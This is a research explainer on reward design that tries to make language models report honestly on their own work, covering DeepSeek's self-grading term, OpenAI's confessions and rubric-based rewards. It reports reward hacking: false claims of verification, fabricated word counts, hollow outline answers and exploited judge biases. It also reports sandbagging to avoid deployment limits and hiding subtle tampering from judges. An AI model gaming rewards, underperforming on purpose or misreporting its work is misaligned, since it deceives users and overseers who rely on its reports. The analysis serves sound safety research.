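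These problems matter under GRPO because when every proof in a group gets a grade of 0, the responses' rewards differ only in the self-grading term. Training then reinforces admissions of failure, but it also reinforces a hopeless proof with an accurate analysis more than a near miss with a poor analysis.

### Evidence that the self-grades became informative

Shao and colleagues tested the final generator on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 32 attempts at each. In each attempt, the generator wrote a proof, graded it and revised it until it gave itself full marks or had written eight versions. For each problem, they then picked the proof with the best self-grade. The verifier graded these proofs significantly higher than the average proof, which would be unlikely if the self-grades carried no information. Proofs also improved as the generator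 made more revisions, which suggests that its criticisms were useful.

Training rewarded the generator for matching the verifier, so the verifier is not an independent judge here. Human experts assessed the model's work on competition problems, including the 2025 IMO, where it solved five of six. The generator checked each proof for these problems 64 times, in separate responses. The fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the others the generator typically found the real flaws. These results are better evidence that the model can recognise a bad proof, but they don't test the self-grade that accompanies a new proof.

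Shao and colleagues don't report how often the generator claimed that a flawed proof was correct, before or after they added the self-grading term, although this problem led to the formula. They also don't compare the formula with one that rewards only the proof, or try weights other than 0.76 and 0.24. That makes it hard to say how much the formula contributed. They started each round of generator training from the verifier's weights, so the generator already had practice in grading proofs. The prompt also contained the grading criteria, a statement that falsely claiming correctness was the worst possible response, and a warning that cheating would be detected and penalized.

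### Systems that dropped the self-grade

DeepSeek reused techniques from DeepSeekMath-V2 within weeks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits them for its Speciale model's gold-medal-level proofs. Two later projects kept the verifier but not the reward for self-grading.

In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade their model's proofs, with a reward of 1 or 0. Written examples, and prompts that asked the model to criticise and repair its failed proofs, taught it to check its work. With repeated checking and revision at test time, it scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO, enough for gold.

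In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with largely the same reward design as DeepSeek's, but set α to 1 and β to 0, which removed the self-grading term. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold cutoff, and relied on 16 separate judgments of each proof during its search. Strong proofs evidently don't require the self-grading term, but these results are little help in deciding whether it makes a model describe its own proofs more honestly.

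The NVIDIA system also shows the risk of treating a verifier's grade as correct. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated its score at about 32, and both gave too much credit to its proofs for the same two problems. A generator rewarded for matching such a verifier's grades would learn to repeat its grading errors.

### Formulas that changed the self-check

Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, adapted the idea to mathematics problems with known answers. The model gives an answer and then declares it "correct" or "incorrect". A right answer earns 1 if declared correct and 0.5 if declared incorrect, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 if declared incorrect and 0 if declared correct.

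If a model believes its proof is correct with probability p, the verdict "correct" has an expected reward of p, and "incorrect" has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting "correct" whenever p is above one third. At p = 0.4, "correct" has an expected reward of 0.40 and "incorrect" has 0.35, even though "incorrect" is more likely to be accurate. This happens because an accurate verdict adds 0.5 when the proof is right but only 0.25 when it is wrong. If the two bonuses were equal, the threshold would be one half. The formula does meet the effort condition, since a deliberate failure earns 0.25 and an honest attempt earns more on average.

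Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct, and their verdicts improved only because their answers did. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Once the answers stopped improving quickly, the models began to identify their mistakes. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with the score that a model would get by always declaring its answer incorrect:

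| Qwen 2.5 model | Training | Answers right | Verdicts right | Always "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Answer only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
| 1.5B | Answer and verdict | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3B | Answer only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| 3B | Answer and verdict | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| 7B | Answer only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| 7B | Answer and verdict | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

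Without a reward for the verdict, the models do little better than always saying "correct". With that reward, the smallest model has the highest verdict score, but mostly because it gets so many answers wrong. The 7B model beats always giving the same verdict by 18 points, compared with 6 for the 1.5B model. On the 2024 AIME, a hard math competition, none of the three models does better than always saying "incorrect".

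Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, used the same distance as DeepSeek when they trained a model to score pairs of its own computer programs between 0 and 1. Without a further rule, the model learned to give every program about 0.5. This is more likely because the model couldn't tell the programs apart than because it was playing safe, which is the paper's explanation. If one program in a pair works and the other doesn't, a model with no idea which is which has an expected reward of 0.5 for any score, so it has no incentive to move away from 0.5. Playing safe wouldn't help, because under this formula a score of 0.5 is never better on average than both 0 and 1. The paper's remedy was to give no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the truth. This removes the reward for 0.5, but the best score to report is still 0 or 1.

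They also warn that a model may start writing empty programs because these are easy to mark as wrong. To prevent this, they trained the scoring only on pairs with at least one working program. DeepSeek's formula has no such rule and relies instead on the proof's larger weight.

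## Rewarding honest reports of misconduct: OpenAI's confessions

DeepSeek's formula adds the reward for an accurate self-grade to the reward for the proof. OpenAI has tried keeping the two rewards separate. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, to write a report called a *confession* after its answer whenever a system message asks for one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that the confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, both stated and implied, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate judge scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the answer's reward, so a model that cheats on a task and then admits to it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

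The judge has no record of which answers broke the rules. If developers had one, they could penalize the violations directly. Because the method works without such a record, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests using it throughout a model's reinforcement learning, rather than only in special safety exercises.

### Pooled and separate rewards

Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and it must now report on its work. A grader gives 1 point for an answer it accepts and 0.5 for a report it accepts as honest. The grader always accepts an admission of cheating as true, but if the model denies cheating, the grader fails to detect it 80% of the time.

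If the grader reads the answer and the report together and gives one pooled reward, an admission loses the point for the answer and earns 0.5. A denial earns 1.5 when the grader misses the cheating and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.2. If the grader instead scores the answer without reading the report, the answer earns 0.8 on average whatever the report says. An admission then adds 0.5, and a denial adds 0.4:

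| How the rewards are set | Admit | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: one grader reads both | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Separate: answer graded without the report | 1.30 | 1.20 |

The denial earns the same reward in both cases. Separating the rewards raises the value of the admission by 0.8, the reward for the answer, which the model now keeps when it is honest.

A developer could also keep the pooled reward and increase the points for honesty. If an honest report earns h and the grader misses a denied violation with probability d, denial earns more on average when d exceeds h/(1 + h). With h at 0.5, the threshold is one third. Raising it to 80% would require an h of 4, so the report would count four times as much as the work.

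### Misbehaving in order to confess

A reward for confessions could encourage a model to misbehave, because a blatant violation is easy to report accurately. Suppose a careful attempt at a hard task has a 60% chance of earning the answer's reward, and cheating has a 50% chance. After the careful attempt, the model can't tell whether it met every instruction, so the judge accepts its report only 70% of the time. After cheating, the judge accepts its confession 95% of the time. If both rewards are worth 1 point and training reinforces the whole response according to their sum, careful work earns 1.30 on average and cheating earns 1.45, even if the answer's grader never sees the report.

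OpenAI's design prevents this by applying the confession reward only to the confession, so the reward never reinforces the earlier cheating. Training on the answer then favors the careful attempt, 0.60 to 0.50. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the same protection when they trained a model's confidence but not its answers.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers also used different examples for the two kinds of training. About a quarter of the time, the model performed a task and then confessed, and training rewarded only the confession's accuracy.

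Training the confession could still affect the answer, because the same network writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model's ordinary weights to report honestly could, in theory, make it worse at its tasks. The paper instead trains the honest reporter as a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, and switches the adapter off while the model writes its answer.

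The separation also has to last. If a developer later uses confessions to find bad answers and penalize them in training, the model again loses its reward for the answer by admitting a violation, as in the first row of the table. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could lose their value if developers use them this way.

### When honesty has better odds

Because the confession and the answer are rewarded separately, the answer's reward is the same whether the model admits a violation or denies it. However, the judge might still accept a false denial. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. Honesty has the higher expected reward when a exceeds d.

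Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession will usually earn more reward than a lie, even with a judge that is easy to fool. In their example, a model faces a programming problem where a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and an attempt to trick the reward model has a 50% chance of working, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose a false denial also fools the confession judge half the time. An honest confession is then better if the judge can verify it more than half the time, which should be easy because the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests. If the judge accepts 90% of such confessions, honesty earns 0.9 on average and lying earns 0.5.

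They expect a to be high because checking one fault the model has pointed out is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The advantage should be largest for blatant and deliberate violations, for which the model can give the clearest evidence.

A denial that fools the judge earns as much as an admission that the judge accepts, so honesty has the higher expected reward only if the judge accepts admissions more often than false denials (a > d). Algebra can't show whether this condition holds, but a developer could test it by planting known violations in a set of answers, attaching an honest report to one copy of each answer and a false report to another, and measuring how often the judge accepts each kind.

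The same test should include answers with no violations. If the judge accepts false admissions more often than honest claims of compliance, the model scores best by confessing every time. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's experiments, gives figures for five tests of whether the model made up facts. In 42.2% of cases, the model made nothing up and confessed to nothing, while in 11% it made nothing up but said that it had. About one in five of the responses with no made-up facts therefore came with a false confession. The model may have been unsure of its facts, but a judge that accepted admissions too readily would produce the same result.

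### Training with a weak judge

Barak and colleagues describe an experiment that deliberately used a weak judge for both answers and confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence was a different length. After writing the letter, it confessed that it had missed the word counts, including in the first sentence.

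As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the word limits. But the model's confessions after such answers became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its failures, even though the same weak judge set the reward.

The confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had met the word limits, so the model didn't get this result by confessing to failure every time. The experiment doesn't show how much the confession reward contributed, because it had no comparison run in which the model learned the trick without being trained to confess. Word counts also suit the argument unusually well, because once a confession names a sentence with the wrong length, even a judge that is bad at counting has only that sentence to check.

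Abhishu tried to reproduce the result with Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. The model had to write five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model, Qwen 3 4B, scored the answers, and training used that score to reward only the answer and its reasoning. A program that counted the words set the reward for the confession.

The small model never learned to add false word counts on its own, so its prompt included an instruction to put a count after each sentence. It usually wrote the number that the task required, whatever the sentence's true length. Over 100 training steps, the share of responses with false counts fell from 95% to 81%, and the share that met all the word limits rose only from 5% to 10%. Confessions became more honest over the same period, while the weak judge wrongly accepted answers that broke the limits slightly more often.

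The reproduction supports OpenAI's result only in part. The false counts came from the prompt, and the model may have written them out of confusion. The confession reward also came from an exact count of sentence lengths, so the reproduction doesn't test whether training still favors honesty when the judge can be fooled. Each figure is based on only 64 responses.

Abhishu also added instructions that pressured the trained model to look compliant. The model still confessed honestly when a prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failed answers would count against its score. When a prompt told it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, the model confessed honestly to only about 3% of its failures.

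### Which confessions improved

OpenAI reports that, averaged across its tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. This percentage is of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of responses, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations. In the five tests for made-up facts, it broke an instruction and confessed in 39.2% of responses, and broke one without confessing in 2.9%, so it left out about 7% of its violations. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of the 12 tests.

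To see what training had changed, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. They used tests unlike the training tasks, each designed to detect a particular kind of bad behavior. Another model sorted the confessions into five groups, according to whether they:

- named the behavior as the reason an instruction wasn't met
- mentioned the behavior somewhere else
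- said they were unsure whether it had happened
- didn't mention it
- denied it

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since most of those confessions were already correct. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to report the behavior as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure.

This improvement may reflect more careful checking rather than a weaker tendency to lie. OpenAI attributes nearly all the remaining omissions to confusion, and its researchers have said they found no deliberate omissions before the training either, so the tests contained little lying for the training to remove. The small-scale experiments also suggest that checking matters. When Abhishu told models without confession training to number every word before reporting, most false confessions disappeared.

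After training, the model's confessions improved for most kinds of bad behavior, but it was less likely to confess fully on a test for *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model learns that the developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the cases Barak and colleagues examined, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

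Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the confession is supposed to reveal. A judge can easily confirm the wrong answers but would have difficulty verifying the motive, so explaining the motive could make the judge more likely to reject the report. That would fit the odds argument, although nobody has tested it. For a developer, the omission is serious because wrong answers reported without a motive look like ordinary mistakes.

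### Violations that are hard to verify

The odds argument also predicts that confessions should fail for violations that are as hard to check as the answer itself. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only 1% of the time, and the judge would misunderstand and reject an honest explanation 5% of the time. Hiding the tampering then earns 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for admitting it. The model can also hide it without claiming a perfect record, by confessing only to something small, such as an awkward tone.

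OpenAI's researchers have said they are trying a heavy penalty for failing to report tampering, and a judge with more computing power than the model it checks. In the example, the penalty for a detected omission would have to exceed 4 points to make honesty the better choice. If the judge detected only one case in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 49 points.

Critics have proposed a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst violation the model truthfully admits. This works even if the judge doesn't notice the omission when a model leaves a violation out. A bonus of 0.05 is enough if the judge accepts 95% of honest explanations, but it has to be about 4 if the judge accepts only 20%. With a bonus that large, a model that had done nothing wrong would gain by inventing a serious violation whenever the judge had more than about a 20% chance of believing it.

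As with DeepSeek's verifier, the model may learn to report what the judge is likely to conclude instead of what it did. This risk is greater with more capable models, because a model that is bad at predicting what the judge will detect earns more reward by reporting its violations.

Confessions can also miss problems that the form doesn't cover. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this and compare confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which doesn't follow a fixed list of questions. They gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought, or both, and asked whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though adding the confession sometimes helped. This is unsurprising because the form covers instructions the model broke, and a hint may influence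 an answer without the model breaking any.

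## Rubrics that pay for claiming work was done

OpenAI gives confessions their own reward. Under a rubric, however, a model's statements about its work are part of the answer, so the judge can count them towards the same score as the work itself.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, show part of a rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. One criterion gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water is not always 7, another gives 9 for mentioning that water's self-ionization absorbs heat, and a third gives 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The judge reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is

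R = Σ w_j g_j / (sum of the positive weights),

where w_j is the weight of a criterion and g_j is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and third would earn 14/23, or 0.61. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, such as not telling someone with neck pain when to see a doctor.

### Testing one criterion at a time

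Because the reward is a sum, a developer can test each criterion separately by finding the easiest text that would earn the mark and asking whether a model could write it without doing the work. For "states that the pH is not always 7", the easiest text is that statement, which gives the user the fact. For "derives the formula", a careful judge would accept only a derivation, but a careless one might accept "the full derivation is given above". For "verifies the result", the easiest text is "I have verified the result". Even a careful judge may have to accept that claim without evidence if the checking happened in reasoning that the judge doesn't see.

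If the judge sometimes accepts a false claim of verification and never deducts points for it, a model that verified nothing never scores worse by making the claim than by staying silent, and sometimes scores better, as in the first section. The rubric gives no more points for an honest "I haven't checked this" than for silence.

Whether claiming also beats doing the work depends on four numbers. Let w be the criterion's share of the total weight, q the chance that a real attempt earns the mark, a the chance that a bare claim earns it, and L the length penalty for the extra text that the work requires. Doing the work has the higher expected reward when

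w(q − a) > L.

Suppose a task asks for a formula, and the reward falls by 0.02 for every 100 words. The few words of a claim cost almost nothing:

| Criterion | Weight | Words needed | Real attempt earns the mark | Bare claim earns the mark | Reward for doing it | Reward for claiming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right formula | 50% | Few | 80% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Derives it | 30% | 400 | 70% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
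| Checks it on an example | 20% | 300 | 90% | 70% | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The model scores highest if it gives the formula, derives it and pretends to have checked it. If the length penalty rises to 0.03 per 100 words, the real derivation earns only 0.09, and pretending to have derived the formula also scores higher than doing it. With no length penalty, doing the work scores higher than pretending on all three criteria. A penalty meant to discourage padding can therefore encourage false claims, because false claims are short. Splitting a rubric into many small criteria has a similar effect, since each criterion is worth less but the work behind it takes just as many words.

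A developer has to measure a. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough starting point. It compares possible judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on ordinary answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In science, passes that the majority rejected made up 4.1% of GPT-5's verdicts, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's and 31.0% of Qwen 3 30B's. These are shares of all verdicts, so the chance of passing an unmet criterion is higher. Bare claims might pass more or less often than ordinary bad answers. A developer can test this by taking good answers, replacing the work with a claim to have done it, and counting how many criteria still pass.

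### Claims in place of derivations

Wang, Shi and colleagues saw this happen in training. They prepared small Qwen 2.5 models for reinforcement learning in two ways, both with a larger model as the teacher. In one, the student learned to copy answers that the teacher had written with access to the rubric and instructions to maximize the score. In the other, on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own text, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the teacher, which again had the rubric. They then trained both versions with GRPO on science questions, with rubric scores from Qwen 3 32B as the reward.

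After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged responses that mentioned the rubric or vouched for their own correctness. The same judge then graded the flagged responses again. This time its instructions were to give no credit for such claims alone, and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content:

| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
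| Copying the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Only flagged responses could lose points, so those from the copying version lost about 0.57 each on average.

One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's possible states. The copying version wrote that it had presented the derivation and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It scored 1.000. The distilled version wrote out formulas and scored 0.648. The claimed word count was almost certainly false, because the judge could read at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

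On 41.2% of the prompts, all eight of the copying version's responses got full marks. Because their scores are equal, the rubric provides no training signal on those prompts, although a length penalty still can. Even if one of the eight had contained a real derivation, it would have scored no higher than the responses that only claimed to have one.

Both versions had the same reward formula and judge, so they had the same incentive to make false claims. The difference probably comes from what they were already writing when reinforcement learning began. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the teacher, told to maximize its score, claimed compliance in its answers, and that the student copied these claims and the judge then rewarded them.

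In a separate run without that instruction, the copying version learned a different shortcut, which was to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the effects on performance. It did neither itself but received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

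*MetaRubric* (2026) calls this *vacuous credit*, meaning a high score for empty assurances or generic advice when the required content is missing. The assurances can also make responses worse. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tested a model trained with an existing rubric reward, Rubric-ARM, on 541 instruction-following prompts. After training, the model ended 133 responses with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before, and 56 of the 133 claimed that the response had followed the instructions. Yet the model broke 63% of the instructions about capitalization. A more lenient scoring method, which also tries each response without its first or last line, raised accuracy by 12 points, so much of the error came from text the model had added around its answers.

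### Judge errors and flaws in the rubric

A better judge would reject many of these claims. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the problem that would solve by training Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS 120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass and calculated the share, by weight, that a stronger panel of three models unanimously rejected.

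With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel considered most of the model's newly gained credit wrong. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 35%, it credited something the response had never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. These three patterns are good candidates to try first when a developer is looking for the lowest-effort text that earns a mark.

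But a more accurate judge didn't make the answers better overall. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the answer from the model trained on medical questions with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

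The rubrics help explain the reversal. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether the content is true or penalize something unwanted carried only 8.6%. The easiest way to satisfy a criterion of the first kind is often just to mention the required item, which an accurate judge has to accept. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they trained only one model per setting.

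### How soon a model finds a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately add known biases. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a set format or self-praise. They trained Qwen 3 4B with one added bias at a time, on instruction-following tasks and medical questions.

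Each of the four biases adds 0.5 to the score of any response that can include the feature without getting worse, so the formula gives the model an equal incentive to exploit each one. In training, however, the model began to exploit the planted words around step 116 on instruction following and step 91 on medical questions, but didn't begin to exploit self-praise until steps 478 and 460, respectively. In two of the eight runs, one that rewarded blessings and one that rewarded a format, the model never exploited the bias.

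The delay seems to depend on how the feature relates to good work at the start. During the first 60 steps, a response that praised itself had only about half the odds of doing its task well, so the rubric score discouraged self-praise while the bonus encouraged it. A 400-step training run would have shown no problem with either self-praise bonus, so finding no false claims in a short run is weak evidence that a formula is safe.

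Self-praise was the slowest bias to take hold and did the most damage. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

### Making up for a missed essential

A model can also score well without making a false claim, by leaving out what matters and adding easier things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this in medical advice. Under a summed rubric, a reminder to drink water may earn as many points as a correct decision about whether someone needs urgent care. The reminder is easy to add, but the decision requires clinical reasoning that the model may get wrong.

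The paper tests the reward before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changes, in points out of 100. It compares the usual sum with two alternatives. One sorts the same criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. The other, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit.

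| Edit | Summed | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changes each reward by about one point, so the smaller figures may be noise. Under the sum, a model gains about six points by deleting its key recommendation and naming one more item. Under ProRubric, the same change leaves its reward roughly unchanged, which is better but still gives it no reason to keep the recommendation. *Reward Engine* (2026) makes this kind of testing routine by trying a reward on counterexamples before use, rerunning all earlier cases after each repair, and then freezing the reward while it is in use.

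Training on the medical rubrics went as the edits suggest. *Coverage* in the next table is the score on rubrics like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model judged both. The figures are for Qwen 3 4B:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
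|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Summed, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen a modest improvement. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. But length doesn't explain the result, because answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

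*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to summing the criteria, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to rubrics that leave out important faults. Both seem to be partly right. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which missing criteria can't explain. But even ProRubric recovered less than 40%. Its groups are still summed, so extra material still raises the score, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups, so the content of the criteria matters too. In writing tasks, however, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the ordinary sum.

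### Kimi K2's rule against self-assessment

A rubric can forbid self-praise. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI trained a model partly on the model's own comparisons of pairs of responses against a set of rubrics. To prevent reward hacking, two of the rules barred responses from opening with compliments to the user or the question, and from explaining why they were good or how they fulfilled the request.

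The second rule reverses the dominance result for a sentence like "this response fully meets your requirements", which is now penalised and brings no reward. But the report's limitations section says the rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". It acknowledges that the rubric may favour responses that appear confident, even on ambiguous questions, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result.

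Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and hedging lowers the reward by h in both cases. A model that believes its answer is right with probability p has an expected reward of p if it states the answer plainly and p − h if it hedges. Stating it plainly is better whether the model is 99% sure or 1% sure, so the user can't tell from the wording how sure the model is. Pairwise comparison doesn't help, because when two responses differ only in a hedge, the plain one wins.

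In practice the effect may be weaker. Kimi K2 could weigh the rules against its own judgment, and Moonshot kept adjusting that judgment during training using tasks with checkable answers. The report doesn't measure how much the rubric changed the model's confidence.

To make hedging honest, a rule must reward a hedge when the answer is wrong. Suppose a hedge lowers the reward by h when the answer is right and raises it by b when the answer is wrong. Hedging then increases the expected reward when p, the probability that the answer is right, is below b/(b + h). With h at 0.1 and b at 0.3, the model maximizes its expected reward by hedging whenever it is less than 75% sure. This is an abstention threshold in another form, and it needs a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

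The ban has the same effect on reports about work. Whether a model checked its result, didn't check it or couldn't, it scores best by not mentioning checking. This removes false claims of checking, but also honest statements such as "I haven't tested this code", which a user would want to read.

### Which repairs change the result

The small rubric from the start of this section can show what different repairs do. Suppose that requiring quoted evidence lowers the chance that a bare claim earns a mark to 5% for every criterion. Suppose also that grouping puts all three criteria together, so that the response earns 1 if all three marks come through and 0 otherwise, and that the judge's mistakes are independent. The expected rewards, after the length penalty, are:

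| Response | Summed | Summed, with quoted evidence | All three must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does all the work | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Only pretends to check the formula | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Doesn't mention a check | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Makes claims and does no work | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Quoted evidence changes the result of the effort test, because doing the work now beats claiming it. It doesn't quite change the result of the dominance test, because a failed claim isn't penalized and the false claim still earns 0.01 more than silence. To make silence better, the developer also has to penalize claims that the judge rejects by more than aw/(1 − a). That penalty has to exceed 0.47 when a claim succeeds 70% of the time, but 0.011 is enough when it succeeds 5% of the time. Unlike Kimi K2's ban, this penalty doesn't apply to honest admissions.

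There is still little evidence that this works in training. Wang, Shi and colleagues used quotations to grade finished responses, not as the training reward. Models trained with the evidence-based judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* ended 15 to 23 of the 541 responses with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 133 under Rubric-ARM. But a third rubric reward in the same comparison, Rubric-RM, led to just 17, so something other than the judge's use of evidence may explain the difference.

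Requiring the judge to quote evidence also works only when the work itself is in the text. If a model writes "I ran the tests and they passed", the judge can quote that sentence whether or not the model ran the tests. When the work happens outside the text, the judge needs a record of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using a program to check whatever a program can check, and giving the judge only the evidence that each criterion needs. For a criterion about test results, that could mean showing the judge the test log and leaving out the model's account of it.

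Grouping the criteria makes a response that only makes claims nearly worthless, and it makes doing the check more rewarding than pretending to. But it also increases the reward for a last false claim. A model that has done everything except the check gains 0.14 by pretending when the criteria are summed, and 0.39 when all three must be met, because missing one then loses the whole reward. Grouping therefore shifts the effort test in the developer's favour but makes the dominance problem worse. It works best with a judge that is hard to fool.

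Randomly omitting criteria changes neither result. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step and scores all the responses in a group on the rest. A false claim of having checked can still earn the mark when the criterion about checking is kept, and doesn't affect the score when it is dropped, so claiming is still never worse than silence.

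Omitting criteria can still slow the model in learning to make false claims. Suppose the responses in a group differ only in whether they contain a false claim that earns one mark. When that criterion is omitted, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With half the criteria missing, training reinforces the false claim only about half as often. A response that is better on many criteria keeps its advantage whichever of them remain. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer the related explanation that omission adds the most noise where an advantage depends on a single criterion, but they treat this as an intuition and haven't established it.

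Their results suggest that leaving out criteria delays the problem rather than eliminating it. They trained Qwen 3 8B on science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger model grade its answers on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% late in training. With about half the criteria missing at each step, the late average was 57.4%. The share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%, so the training judge still gave a good deal of false credit. The gain in score was smaller in medicine, from 28.2% to 30.1%.

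Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the scores further. But removing about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score in medicine than removing none.

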